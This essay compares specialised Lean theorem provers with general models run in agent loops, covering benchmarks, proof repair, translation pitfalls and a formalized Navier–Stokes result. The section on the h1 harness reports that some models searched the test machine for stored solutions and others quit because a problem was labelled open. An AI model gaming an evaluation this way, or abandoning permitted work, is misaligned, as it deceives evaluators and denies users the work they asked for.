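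A sketch doesn't always make a theorem easier. One of DeepSeek's published examples is a 1992 olympiad problem, which asks for the whole numbers 1 < p < q < r such that (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) divides pqr − 1. The useful idea is to bound the quotient k. Since p ≥ 2, q ≥ 3 and r ≥ 4,

k < p/(p − 1) · q/(q − 1) · r/(r − 1) ≤ 2 · 3/2 · 4/3 = 4,

so k is 1, 2 or 3. Checking each case gives (2, 4, 8) and (3, 5, 15). The prover found this bound in its informal reasoning and used it in its final proof. But its Lean sketch has only four claims: p ≥ 2, q ≥ 3, r ≥ 4, and the theorem itself. A smaller prover that received that sketch would still have had to think of bounding k.

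Synthetic problems give a prover more to practise on at the right level of difficulty. In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) made some from failed proof attempts, using the Lean tactic `extract_goal` to turn each unfinished goal into a separate statement and adding its negation in case the goal was false. They also asked Qwen3-32B, a general model, for easier versions of problems the prover couldn't solve and harder versions of those it could.

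Lin and colleagues also trained their prover to repair its own proofs. After a failed attempt, the prover reads Lean's error messages and tries again, up to twice in their main tests. With 32 attempts, repair raised the 32B prover's miniF2F score from 88.1% to 90.4%. With up to five repairs and more room for text, it averaged 92.7%, slightly more than the 92.2% it reached with 8,192 attempts and no repairs. The gain shrank markedly when they withheld the error messages, so the prover was using them.

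Other groups have combined these techniques. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025), for example, splits a theorem into parts when Goedel-Prover-V2 fails to prove it directly.

### An 8B prover against a 671B prover

Lin and colleagues report that their 8B prover outperforms DeepSeek's 671B prover, which is more than 80 times larger. These are the miniF2F scores at equal numbers of attempts, with reasoning but without repair:

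| Prover | 32 attempts | 1,024 attempts | 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7B | 75.6% | 79.9% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671B | 82.4% | 86.6% | 88.9% |
| Kimina-Prover, 70B | 84.0% | 87.7% | not reported |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 8B | 84.6% | 87.9% | 90.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | 88.1% | 91.8% | 92.2% |

The 8B prover performs slightly better at every budget. At 8,192 attempts, it leads by 1.3 percentage points, or three problems out of 244.

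Comparisons within one family of provers show more clearly how model size trades against the number of attempts. Goedel's 8B prover needs 8,192 attempts to reach 90.2%, while the 32B prover passes that score somewhere between 64 and 128. The model four times larger therefore needed roughly 64 to 128 times fewer attempts. DeepSeek's 7B prover with 8,192 attempts comes close to the score its 671B prover gets with 32, which is 256 times fewer. The larger models therefore probably need less compute to reach the same score, especially as DeepSeek's 671B model uses only a small part of its parameters for each token.

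Ren and colleagues say the gap between their two models "widens considerably" as attempts increase from 1 to 8,192. Most of the widening happens within the first 32 attempts. The gap is 3.3 points at one attempt, 6.8 at 32 and 6.9 at 8,192.

miniF2F is also a poor place to look for differences, because the good provers solve nearly all of it. DeepSeek's 671B prover solved all 70 of its school algebra problems and half of its 20 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. PutnamBench leaves more room, and there the small model fell far behind. With 32, 128 and 1,024 attempts, DeepSeek's 7B prover solved 9, 10 and 11 of 658 problems, while the 671B prover solved 22, 33 and 49. Thirty-two times as many attempts brought the small model two more problems and the large one 27.

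In one exception, the 7B prover solved 23 PutnamBench problems when it skipped the written reasoning, more than the 671B prover did in the same mode. The 671B prover never solved 13 of these problems. Many of those 13 solutions relied on `Cardinal.toNat`, a Mathlib function that converts the size of a possibly infinite set into an ordinary number. Ren and colleagues present this as a skill that the model discovered during training. But the model may have found a bug in Lean, since one unusual technique solved so many problems that a much larger model couldn't. Replaying the proofs in a newer version of Lean, with an independent checker, would test that explanation.

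Goedel's result on PutnamBench is stronger than its result on miniF2F, but it comes from the larger of the two models. With 32 attempts and no repair, the 32B prover solved 43 problems, against 22 for DeepSeek's 671B prover. With repair and 184 attempts, it solved 86. Lin and colleagues list no PutnamBench score for the 8B prover, so the claim that an 8B model can beat a 671B model rests on miniF2F, the easier benchmark.

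There is little information about size for the strongest recent provers. ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5, whose size is undisclosed, solved 581 PutnamBench problems with a budget of ten days on an Nvidia H20 chip, according to a table by Li and colleagues. Mistral released Leanstral 1.5, an open model trained for Lean, in 2026. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) uses a general model to repeatedly split theorems and repair proofs, and suggests that a Lean-specific model like Leanstral could cut the cost. It also warns of a "model-capability floor", below which the model can't plan, repair or judge proofs well enough and repeating the loop loses much of its advantage.

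### Where the small provers learned

The small provers learned a great deal from large models:

| Prover | Starting weights | Larger models behind its training data |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, 7B | DeepSeekMath | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (236B) wrote comments that explain the proofs |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7B | the V1.5 base model | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (671B) wrote proofs |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (671B) wrote proofs and repairs; Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-32B helped to write the problems |
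| Li and colleagues' Kimina prover, 8B | Kimina-Prover-Distill | Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained how to repair failed proofs |

For Goedel-Prover-V2, DeepSeek's 7B and 671B provers first attempted a large set of statements, and the successful proofs became training data for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. The 671B prover then produced examples of proof repair, using 144 Nvidia H100 chips. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 50,000 formal statements along with its reasoning, which Lin and colleagues used to train the model that translated further problems into Lean. The 8B model that beat the 671B model was therefore trained partly on its proofs. The developers had shifted much of the large-model computation to training, where it is done once instead of every time someone wants a proof.

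Developers also moved search into training through expert iteration, in which they run a prover on many statements, train it on the proofs that Lean accepts, and repeat. If the prover has a 1 in 10,000 chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, about 23,000 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one proof. Once the prover has learned from that proof, it may prove similar theorems in a few attempts. Counting only the attempts on the benchmark leaves out all of this earlier search.

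How much this matters to a planner depends on what "weak" means. If general models stopped improving, the existing 671B teacher could still write examples. But the success of Goedel's 8B prover is not evidence that a planner could do without large models altogether.

Goedel's 8B prover also surpassed its teacher, DeepSeek's 671B prover, which it could not have done by copying alone. DeepSeek's 7B prover is almost the same size and learned from the same teacher, yet with 32 attempts it scores 75.6% to Goedel's 84.6%. Goedel's prover had extra training in repair and a supply of synthetic problems, both of which a planner could fund even if general models stopped improving. It also started from Qwen3, a newer general model. Nobody has published how much of the nine-point gap comes from the extra training and problems and how much from the newer starting model.

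### Training a prover for its search budget

Ordinary training can reduce how much a prover gains from a larger search budget. Lin and colleagues found that late in training their prover became more likely to succeed on its first attempt, but its score with 32 attempts fell because the attempts grew more alike. They partly reversed this by averaging the trained prover's weights with those of the model it started from, which made the attempts somewhat more varied.

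Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Direct Optimization of Generators for Search in Automated Theorem Proving*, change the training itself. Normally a model that imitates a proof gives every tactic in it the same weight, as if it had one chance to write the proof without a mistake. A prover with a search budget can afford to miss. Their simplest method divides a budget of N attempts evenly among the L steps of the proof, so that each step gets K = N/L tries. A step with probability p then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, and training gives it the weight

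K · p · (1 − p)ᴷ⁻¹ / (1 − (1 − p)ᴷ).

For a four-step proof and a budget of 256, K is 64. A tactic the prover already proposes one time in ten gets a weight of about 0.008, since 64 tries will almost certainly include it. A tactic it proposes one time in a hundred gets about 0.72. Training therefore concentrates on the steps where the search is likely to fail.

A test of the idea used Qwen2.5-Math, a 7B mathematics model, and 458 Mathlib theorems that it hadn't trained on. With 256 tactics per theorem, the model with ordinary training proved 21.2% of the theorems by making independent attempts and 23.8% with a search that always continues from the most promising state. The simple method raised these to 25.1% and 26.9%. A more complicated method that takes account of how the search works did better than the simple one on independent attempts, at 26.6%, but worse on the search.

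That second method, with a separate model for each budget, improved best-first search by 4.4 points at 16 tactics, 4.6 at 64 and 6.9 at 256. This suggests the method helps more with larger budgets, but the margins of error overlap and the largest budget was tested on fewer theorems. The theorems had short proofs, of two to five steps. On longer proofs the gain could be larger, because there are more places for a search to fail, or smaller, because the model may have no chance of finding some steps.

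### Compressing the compiler's feedback

Li and colleagues make the search itself more efficient, building on the observation that Lean's error messages vary much less than the faulty proofs that cause them. On miniF2F, three kinds of message accounted for more than half of the errors of Kimina's 8B prover: a failed attempt to prove an inequality, a name that doesn't exist, and goals left unproved. A prover that learns how to respond to each kind of message can apply what it learned to many theorems.

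At each step their prover sees only the theorem, one failed proof and its error messages, without the history of earlier attempts. It can repair that proof or start afresh, and a second network trained on past searches estimates which is more promising. The number of PutnamBench problems solved rose as follows:

| Prover | 64 attempts | 128 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina, 8B, as released | 10 | 10 | 10 |
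| Kimina, 8B, with repair | 20 | 23 | 25 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B, without repair | 32 | 38 | 41 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B, with repair | 63 | 82 | 110 |

The Goedel prover also generated about half as many output tokens in total with 256 attempts, although it processed more input tokens. Additional training on ordinary proofs hardly helped. A version of Goedel-Prover-V2 trained on about twice as many examples, all proofs without repairs, solved 44 problems.

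Li and colleagues use the same arithmetic as for pass@k to show that repair helps only when the chance of fixing a failed proof exceeds the chance of writing a correct one from scratch. On easy problems, starting again works just as well. Some errors are also hard to repair. When the tactic `linarith` failed to prove an inequality on the hardest miniF2F problems, the prover fixed the error less than once in a thousand tries, even though that error message was the most common one in its training data. Such a failure often means that the claim doesn't follow from the facts available at that point, so the prover has to find a different argument.

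Repair helped both models, and the 8B model, which had not improved with extra attempts before, now improved slowly. This is good news for planners because the gains required no change to the base models or their size. But at 256 attempts, the larger prover gained 69 problems and the smaller one 15, so repair widened the gap between them.

### A clean test of size against search

The provers above differ in size, base model, teachers and training methods at once. A clean test would use one family of base models, released together in several sizes, and train each on the same statements. It would repeat the training with proofs from a large teacher, with proofs from a small one, and with only the proofs each model found itself. Each version would get the same amount of computing at proof time, measured by tokens and the computation per token instead of by attempts. The test problems would need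 to be harder than miniF2F and newer than the base models' training data.

Lin and colleagues have come closest to a controlled comparison of model size and search budget. Their 8B and 32B provers start from the same family and follow nearly the same training recipe, and they report results for both at nine budgets from 32 to 8,192 attempts. But both provers learned from the same 671B teacher, and the published curves are for miniF2F. Ousherovitch and Tewari vary the budget for only one model size. Li and colleagues tested how much of their gain came from Claude's explanations and how much from learning to repair proofs, but their two provers come from different families.

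None of these experiments changes the teacher throughout training, which would test dependence most directly. Such an experiment should be affordable with small models. If small models that learned only from their own proofs kept gaining on PutnamBench as their budgets grew, a planner could expect money to make up for weak general models. If they stopped at a handful of problems, as Kimina's 8B prover did before Li and colleagues retrained it, then the large teachers were providing something that small models do not learn from their own proofs.

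## General models with a Lean compiler against specialised provers

The DeepSeek and Goedel provers got most of their skill from extra training on Lean. In 2026 several groups skipped that training, connected an off-the-shelf general model to Lean and a Mathlib search tool, and ran it until a proof passed or the money ran out. On most published tests, this approach now solves more problems than a specialised prover does. But many of those tests change the model, tools and budget together, so identifying the source of the gain takes some care.

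### How an agent proves a theorem

Suppose an agent has to prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n². It starts with a draft by induction:

```lean
theorem odd_sum (n : ℕ) : ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ n ih =>
    rw [ih]
    ring
```

The `zero` case covers n = 0. The `succ` case assumes the claim for n, under the name `ih`, and must prove it for n + 1. Lean accepts the `zero` case but rejects `rw [ih]`, because that tactic looks for the left side of `ih` in the goal and doesn't find it. Lean's error message includes the proof state:

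```
n : ℕ
ih : ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2
⊢ ∑ i ∈ Finset.range (n + 1), (2 * i + 1) = (n + 1) ^ 2
```

The sum in the goal has one more term than the sum in `ih`. The agent searches Mathlib for a lemma that splits off the last term of a sum, finds `Finset.sum_range_succ`, and changes the failing line to `rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]`. The goal becomes n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)², which the algebra tactic `ring` proves.

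Hard theorems need hundreds of these rounds, so the program around the model, or harness, matters a lot. In h1, the plain loop that Moalla and colleagues built, the model edits one file, and Lean compiles it after every edit. The model can search Mathlib in ordinary words or by the shape of a formula, and can test a fragment without changing the file. When it submits a proof, a separate checker compares the theorem with the original statement and looks for forbidden axioms. If the checker rejects the proof, a separate language model call summarises what Lean has verified and what failed, and the model continues from the file and these notes. One successful run went through 1,123 rounds of note-taking, and the longest took 95 hours.

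The loop also has to keep the model from giving up or looking for a stored solution. Some models searched the test machine for one, and others stopped because a problem was listed as open. Moalla and colleagues wrote long instructions to prevent both habits and compared them with one-line instructions on six open Erdős problems. One attempt with the long instructions did better than six attempts with the short ones, with the same $150 limit per attempt. The long instructions give general advice on working in Lean but no mathematics specific to the problems.

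### A hundred statements, with and without Lean

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind-led collection of 7,559 Lean statements, of which 1,642 are open research problems. As a test, its developers randomly chose 100 statements that are not open problems. Of these, 50 are solved research problems, 34 are small checks that a definition behaves as intended, and 16 come from textbooks or supporting theory. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on the same problems, and the last row of the table shows their results.

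| System | Solved | What it could use |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | one answer, no Lean |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.6% | one answer, no Lean |
| Leanstral 1.5 | 38% | Lean and a command line |
| AlphaProof, 3 billion parameters | 48.7% | 16,000 search steps in Lean |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 62% | Lean and a command line |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 66% | Lean and AlphaProof, up to $100 per problem |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68% | Lean and a command line |
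| Gemini 3.1 Pro in h1 | 73% | Lean and Mathlib search, up to $150 per problem |

AlphaProof scored 48.7% and Gemini 22.2%, but AlphaProof tried thousands of tactics in Lean, while Gemini had to write a whole proof without compiling anything. These scores alone therefore don't show that a small specialised prover beats a large general model. Lean tools roughly doubled the scores of the general models that received them. *Formal Conjectures* ran Gemini with tools only within AlphaProof Nexus, the Google DeepMind system that combines Gemini with AlphaProof. In h1, the same Gemini model matched Nexus's 66% with a limit of $25 per problem.

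AlphaProof's score is also lower than it could be, because its developers left out the further training on variants of each problem that had considerably raised its scores on Putnam and olympiad problems. They did increase its search from 1,000 to 16,000 steps, but this added less than six points.

General models are also cheaper. Moalla and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive open model, equals AlphaProof's score in h1 for less than $0.30 per problem, and it reaches 64% at $4.89. All these scores are a little uncertain. An audit found that 14 of the 100 statements don't match what their authors meant, and four of those can't be proved as written. General models may also have read published proofs of the research problems, since only the formal proofs were hidden from them.

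### AlphaProof Nexus and simpler agents on open problems

Testing on open problems reduces the risk that a model has memorised the answer. Google DeepMind also tried hardest to combine a general model with a specialised prover on these problems. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) describes the combined system, AlphaProof Nexus, which keeps a population of Lean sketches whose gaps are marked `sorry`. Copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro each try to improve a sketch and can pass a gap to AlphaProof. A smaller Gemini model ranks the sketches by how plausible, clear and novel they look, and highly ranked sketches are more likely to be developed further. The search ends when a sketch has no gaps left and passes the checker.

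Nexus settled nine open Erdős problems and 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database. Google DeepMind also tested a basic version, a single agent that works in a loop with Lean's feedback, without AlphaProof or a population of sketches. According to Moalla and colleagues, the basic version could match or beat the full one at lower cost if it had enough attempts.

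Moalla and colleagues then tested h1 on the six Erdős problems for which Google DeepMind had published separate results, again with Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the five problems that every system solved at least once, the results were:

| System | Success rate | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Nexus, basic, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
| Nexus, full | 76% | $317 |
| h1, one attempt | 82.5% | $121 |

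These costs exclude groups of attempts that all failed. Including them raises h1's cost to $138. On the sixth problem, Erdős 125, full Nexus kept an advantage over both its basic version and h1, whose 16 attempts all ended because Lean timed out. Full Nexus differs from the basic version in several ways, so this result doesn't show whether the advantage came from AlphaProof or from the population of sketches. The choice of problems also favours Nexus, because it had already solved all six.

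Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, tested general models on the 492 OEIS conjectures, giving them a simple loop, a command line, a text editor and ordinary mathematical software. Each model had one attempt per conjecture and could spend up to $50 on it. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 (30%), GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%, compared with 9% for Nexus. The general models' average cost per solved conjecture was between $6 and $10, and Nexus's developers estimated theirs at about $10.

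That gap overstates the advantage of a simple loop, because Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 came out two to three months after the Gemini model in Nexus. The new results have also had less review. A person checked all 44 conjectures that Nexus settled and found no faulty translations, but Adamczewski took the statements as they were and expects some to be wrong. Most of the conjectures have probably had little attention from mathematicians, and Zhi-Wei Sun, a prolific proposer of conjectures, wrote 37% of them.

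Adamczewski also tried to improve the simple agent. Giving it 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference, and neither did a more elaborate version that could delegate work to other agents and keep a to-do list. However, on a random sample of 100 of the conjectures, the success rate rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, and the best model settled 44% with up to $200 for each conjecture.

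### Putnam 2025

The 2025 Putnam competition is a useful test because its 12 problems are newer than some of the models that attempted them. ByteDance reported that its specialised Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11, and Axiom Math's AxiomProver solved all 12.

Numina, a group that develops AI for mathematics, also solved all 12 problems, using only general models. Its agent ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and could consult Gemini 3 Pro for proofs in ordinary language. For A5, the hardest problem, Numina designed a procedure in which a coordinator divided the proof among other agents, with a budget of $1,000.

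Moalla and colleagues used the same formal statements to separate the loop from the model:

| Loop | Model | Solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numina's, without the Gemini helper | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 of 12 | not reported |
| h1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 of 12 | $1,429 |
| h1 | GPT-5.2 | 12 of 12 | $565 |

The better loop solved three more problems with the same model, and switching models within the same loop solved five more at less than half the cost. GPT-5.2 proved A5 for about $82 with no special procedure. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro later solved all 12 problems in h1 for about $7 to $8 each, but they could have seen solutions during training.

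### Where specialised provers do better

Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026), in *MathAdv*, found the opposite ranking on problems from 13 areas of undergraduate and graduate mathematics. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved the most problems in the main comparison, 21.88%, ahead of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with tree search at 16.56%. Three general models without an agent loop did much worse, with DeepSeek-R1 solving 10.94%, GPT-5.4 10.62% and DeepSeek-V3.2 5.31%. The percentages seem to be out of 320 problems, although only 298 have Lean statements, which would mean Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 70 theorems and GPT-5.4 proved 34.

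The missing agent loop explains some, but perhaps not all, of this gap. Yuan and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which could compile proofs and search the library. It proved 21 theorems that GPT-5.4 alone had missed. Even if it also proved all 34 that GPT-5.4 had proved alone, the total would be 55, well short of Goedel's 70. Most of the agent's proofs were short, and only seven used a chain of three or more intermediate results, so Codex mainly helped GPT-5.4 express arguments it could already find.

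Goedel-Prover-V2's lead depends on the kind of mathematics. It was strongest in number theory and linear algebra, which Yuan and colleagues suggest may reflect its training on competition-style problems. Codex did best of the tested systems in combinatorics and functional analysis. No system proved anything in topology. Specialised provers may also rely more on familiar wording. Experts rewrote 30 theorems to look different but require the same reasoning. Goedel-Prover-V2 proved six only in their original form and none only in their rewritten form. GPT-5.4 proved two only in their original form and one only in its rewritten form.

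Using both kinds of model can work better than using either. Liu, Yu and He (2026), in *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving*, combined DeepSeek's 7B prover with GPT-5-mini on theorems from seven real Lean projects, where a proof often depends on definitions and lemmas in the same project. The general model makes better use of that surrounding material, while the specialised one writes more reliable tactics. Their method works in four steps:

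1. Each model writes a proof.
2. If neither compiles, the general model picks the one that looks easier to repair.
3. The general model repairs that proof using Lean's errors, and keeps a new version only if it judges it better than the old one.
4. If several repairs in a row are no better, both models start afresh.

With up to 32 calls per theorem, this method's pass rate was 12.8 points above the average of the two models working alone, and it made about a fifth fewer calls. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the general model, the combination proved 52.9% of the theorems, compared with 44.2% for Gemini alone and 46.7% for DeepSeek's prover. The repair steps account for some of the gain, but pooling proofs from both models also beat either one. All of these models are small and date from 2025, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether a 7B prover would still add anything to Opus 5. It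 is one of the more encouraging results for planners who have to work with weak general models, because the method improved on two existing models without further training.

Routine lemmas may not need a specialised prover. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a frontier model directs a formalization project and passes lemmas to cheaper models. To choose those models, the team tested seven general models separately on 52 lemmas from finished Lean projects, with one attempt per lemma.

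| Model | Solved | Cost per solved lemma |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Turbo | 52 | $0.080 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51 | $0.421 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49 | $0.526 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 | $0.041 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45 | $0.218 |

The most expensive model cost almost 13 times as much as the cheapest for about the same result. Asher and colleagues warn that one attempt per lemma can't rank models whose scores are this close, and even the harder lemmas were easy enough for most of the models. They didn't test a specialised prover, which would have to compete with general models that already prove such lemmas for 4 to 8 cents each.

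### The model, the tools and the budget

Access to Lean matters more than most differences between models. In *Formal Conjectures*, the general models scored between 22% and 39% without tools, and the three of them also tested with tools then scored between 59% and 68%. Part of this gain comes from a larger budget, because a model that can compile its work also writes far more text.

To separate the effect of the tools from that of the budget, Moalla and colleagues removed tools from h1 and left the rest of the loop in place. With all its tools, h1 solved 69 of 100 Putnam problems. It solved 49 without the search tools, the scratch area for testing fragments and the tool for inspecting goals and definitions. On FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at the level of doctoral exams or above, the score fell from 63 to 49. With any one search tool, h1 recovered most of the loss. Apparently the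 model needs some way to look up a lemma or try out an idea, but the particular way matters little.

How the loop handles feedback made an even bigger difference. AxProverBase, another simple agent, writes a complete new proof after each round of feedback instead of editing a file. With the same Gemini 3 Flash model and a $20 limit, it solved 18 of those Putnam problems, compared with h1's 69. Over 40% of its failed compilations stopped at an invalid import line, which h1 avoids by importing all of Mathlib in advance. Claude Code has a different weakness, which is that the model can decide to stop. With Opus 4.8 on FATE-X, it solved 63 problems in its default setup and 73 with h1's instructions and Lean tools. In h1, where a rejected proof always leads to another round, Opus 4.8 solved 83.

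This helps explain why general models did badly on MathAdv but so well elsewhere. Even the GPT-5.4 agent ran in a general coding tool, and differences between such tools are as large as the gap between GPT-5.4 and Goedel-Prover-V2.

The number of attempts is an even worse measure of budget for agents than for the open provers, because a single attempt in one recent system can include up to 16 revisions of a whole proof plan. Dollar cost is a better measure, but it can vary widely with a model's reasoning setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 89 of the 100 Putnam problems at an average cost of $20.63 on a low setting, and 99 at $5.34 on a high one. On the high setting, it wrote more text per step but had far fewer failed compilations.

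More money raises scores when the model stays the same, though slowly. On the 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures*, raising Gemini's spending limit from $25 to $150 took its score from 66 to 73. On FormalQualBench, a set of 23 theorems at the level of doctoral exams, moving to the next version of the general model gained more than removing the time limit. In h1, Opus 4.7 proved eight theorems within four hours and nine with no time limit. Its successor, Opus 4.8, proved 13 with no time limit, at a similar cost per theorem. GPT-5.6 Sol proved 11 within four hours and 14 without the limit. These are mostly single runs on a small set of problems, so a difference of one or two theorems may be luck.

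The strong view of dependence predicts this pattern, but companies don't publish how they train their general models, and some of the improvement may come from extensive practice on Lean. If it does, a successor like Opus 4.8 is partly a specialised prover as well as a general model, and a planner could get the same gain by funding Lean training for an older model. That wouldn't work if the improvement comes from better general reasoning.

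### What specialised training still adds

For someone who can pay for a frontier model and run it in a good loop, a specialised prover now adds little on competition problems. With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems with one run per problem. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it also settled eight of 236 open problems from *Formal Conjectures*. The best evidence for keeping a specialised prover in the system is a single problem, Erdős 125.

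Specialised training is more useful to people who must run a small model on their own computers, for example because they can't send confidential code to an outside company. Leanstral 1.5 uses only about 6 billion of its parameters for each token, yet with tools it solved as many of the *Formal Conjectures* statements as Opus 5 did without them. But these users could also choose DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open general model that solved 43 of the FATE-X algebra problems, compared with Leanstral's published 34.

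A safety planner may care more about a system's other abilities than about which system scores higher. Yuan and colleagues gave some of the models multiple-choice questions about which theorem or method would solve a problem. GPT-5.4 answered 83% correctly, while two early Goedel provers scored 21% and 20%. Guessing would score about 20% if every question had five options, as the published example does. The Goedel provers also correctly answered only 4.9% of problems that asked for a number or formula in ordinary language, compared with 64.2% for GPT-5.4.

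Training on Lean seems to have caused some of this narrowness. The base version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 got 53% of the multiple-choice questions right, and the version trained on Lean proofs got 33%. But that training also raised its score on the ordinary-language problems from 26% to 32%. When Yuan and colleagues added a plain-English hint to the theorem, the general models proved more and the two Goedel provers proved fewer. This also suggests that the Goedel provers had lost some ability to use ordinary language.

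A planner could see a prover's inability to follow English instructions as an advantage, because it makes the prover harder to misuse as an assistant. However, these tests cover only mathematics and don't measure skills such as finding security flaws. They also leave out Goedel-Prover-V2, the strongest specialised prover in the study.

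## Translating mathematics into formal statements

The provers and agents compared so far received their theorems in Lean, but for a new result a person or a model has to write the formal statement first. Translation is harder to learn by practice than proving, because the kernel rejects a wrong proof but accepts a valid proof of a mistranslated statement.

### How a plausible translation goes wrong

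For natural numbers a, b and c, the quantity a³ + b³ + c³ − 3abc is never negative. The usual proof takes an idea, which is to rewrite the expression as (a + b + c) times half of (a − b)² + (b − c)² + (c − a)². Here is a word-for-word translation into Lean, with a proof that Lean accepts:

```lean
theorem cubes (a b c : ℕ) : a ^ 3 + b ^ 3 + c ^ 3 - 3 * a * b * c ≥ 0 := by
  exact Nat.zero_le _
```

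The proof uses only the fact that every natural number is at least zero. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 2 − 5 = 0. The left side therefore couldn't be negative, whatever the expression was. The same line would prove that 3abc − a³ − b³ − c³ ≥ 0, which is false in ordinary arithmetic when a = 1 and b = c = 0. A faithful translation avoids subtraction and states the inequality as `3 * a * b * c ≤ a ^ 3 + b ^ 3 + c ^ 3`, which needs a real proof.

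Subtraction can also make the formal version of a true theorem false. Because √2 is irrational, x² − 2y² is never 0 for positive whole numbers x and y. If a translator declares x and y as natural numbers, then x = y = 1 is a counterexample, since Lean computes 1 − 2 as 0.

Division causes similar trouble. Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, give the example of "3/2 = 1.5". A translator that doesn't specify the type of number may produce 3/2 = 1, because division of natural numbers rounds down. Lean also requires every function to return a value for every input, so its libraries assign a default value to expressions a mathematician would call undefined. A number divided by zero is 0, and so is an infinite sum that doesn't converge. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, had this problem with a theorem that puts an upper bound on a sum. Their first Lean version was true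 even for divergent series, so they added the condition that the series converges.

### Statements, proofs and definitions

Translation covers three tasks. The simplest is to translate a statement whose terms Mathlib already defines, as in the examples above. The translator has to choose the right types and conditions, and the result is usually a few lines that an expert can read.

Translation is harder when definitions are missing and have to be built. Yanahama and Sannai report that when Wu and colleagues analysed 150 failed translations in 2022, the most common fault was a definition that didn't match the intended one. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), Lu, Tjoa and Cirac quote the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's warning that "definitions are more dangerous than proofs". They had to build libraries for parts of quantum theory that Mathlib lacked.

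Translating a proof means expressing a written argument in Lean so that Lean can check it. An AI system can easily fail at this without anyone noticing. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1, along with a wrong proof that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. ChatGPT wrote a Lean proof with the correct roots, and it compiled. This established the theorem but did not check the written proof, which is still wrong.

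This happens because the system usually revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it, so it can succeed by repairing an error in the written argument or replacing the argument altogether. That is fine if a user only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it is a problem if readers take the Lean code as evidence that the written proof is correct.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that it can, because a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time while its energy stays finite. This would establish statements C and D in the official problem description, the two versions in which smooth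 solutions can fail.

About 10,000 agents working at once found the proof, about 88 hours after the first agents started. They ran on an internal model that OpenAI calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to formalise and verify the result in Lean. In this case a weaker model could formalise a stronger model's proof, although GPT-6 Astra was itself among the strongest models available.

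OpenAI published a paper together with Lean code that it described as a formalization of the paper's results. Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), posted on the blog Computational Complexity the day after the announcement, noted that researchers had begun using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others could follow.

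In October, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his co-authors compared the paper with the code. Bastounis and colleagues describe two places where the code differs from the paper.

One lemma in the Lean proof is slightly weaker than the paper's version. It is an estimate about undoing a derivative on a torus, a surface where each direction wraps around. The method splits a function F into waves of different frequencies k. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink like 1/|k|^(m+4). Undoing the derivative can enlarge each wave by a factor of about |k|, and taking m derivatives of the answer enlarges it by another |k|^m, which leaves 1/|k|³. These terms have a finite sum over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies, so the paper's estimate holds with four extra derivatives. The Lean proof uses a cruder argument that leaves 1/|k|⁴, so it needs five. Its lemma is still strong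 enough for the Lean proof of the main theorem.

The other difference is in a bound on pressure, which is one step in proving that two solutions must be the same. The paper bounds the pressure using only the size of the difference between the two velocities, while the Lean version also uses how fast that difference changes in space. The Lean proof replaces a theorem that the paper cites from the literature with an easier one, so Lean has never checked the paper's own argument at this step.

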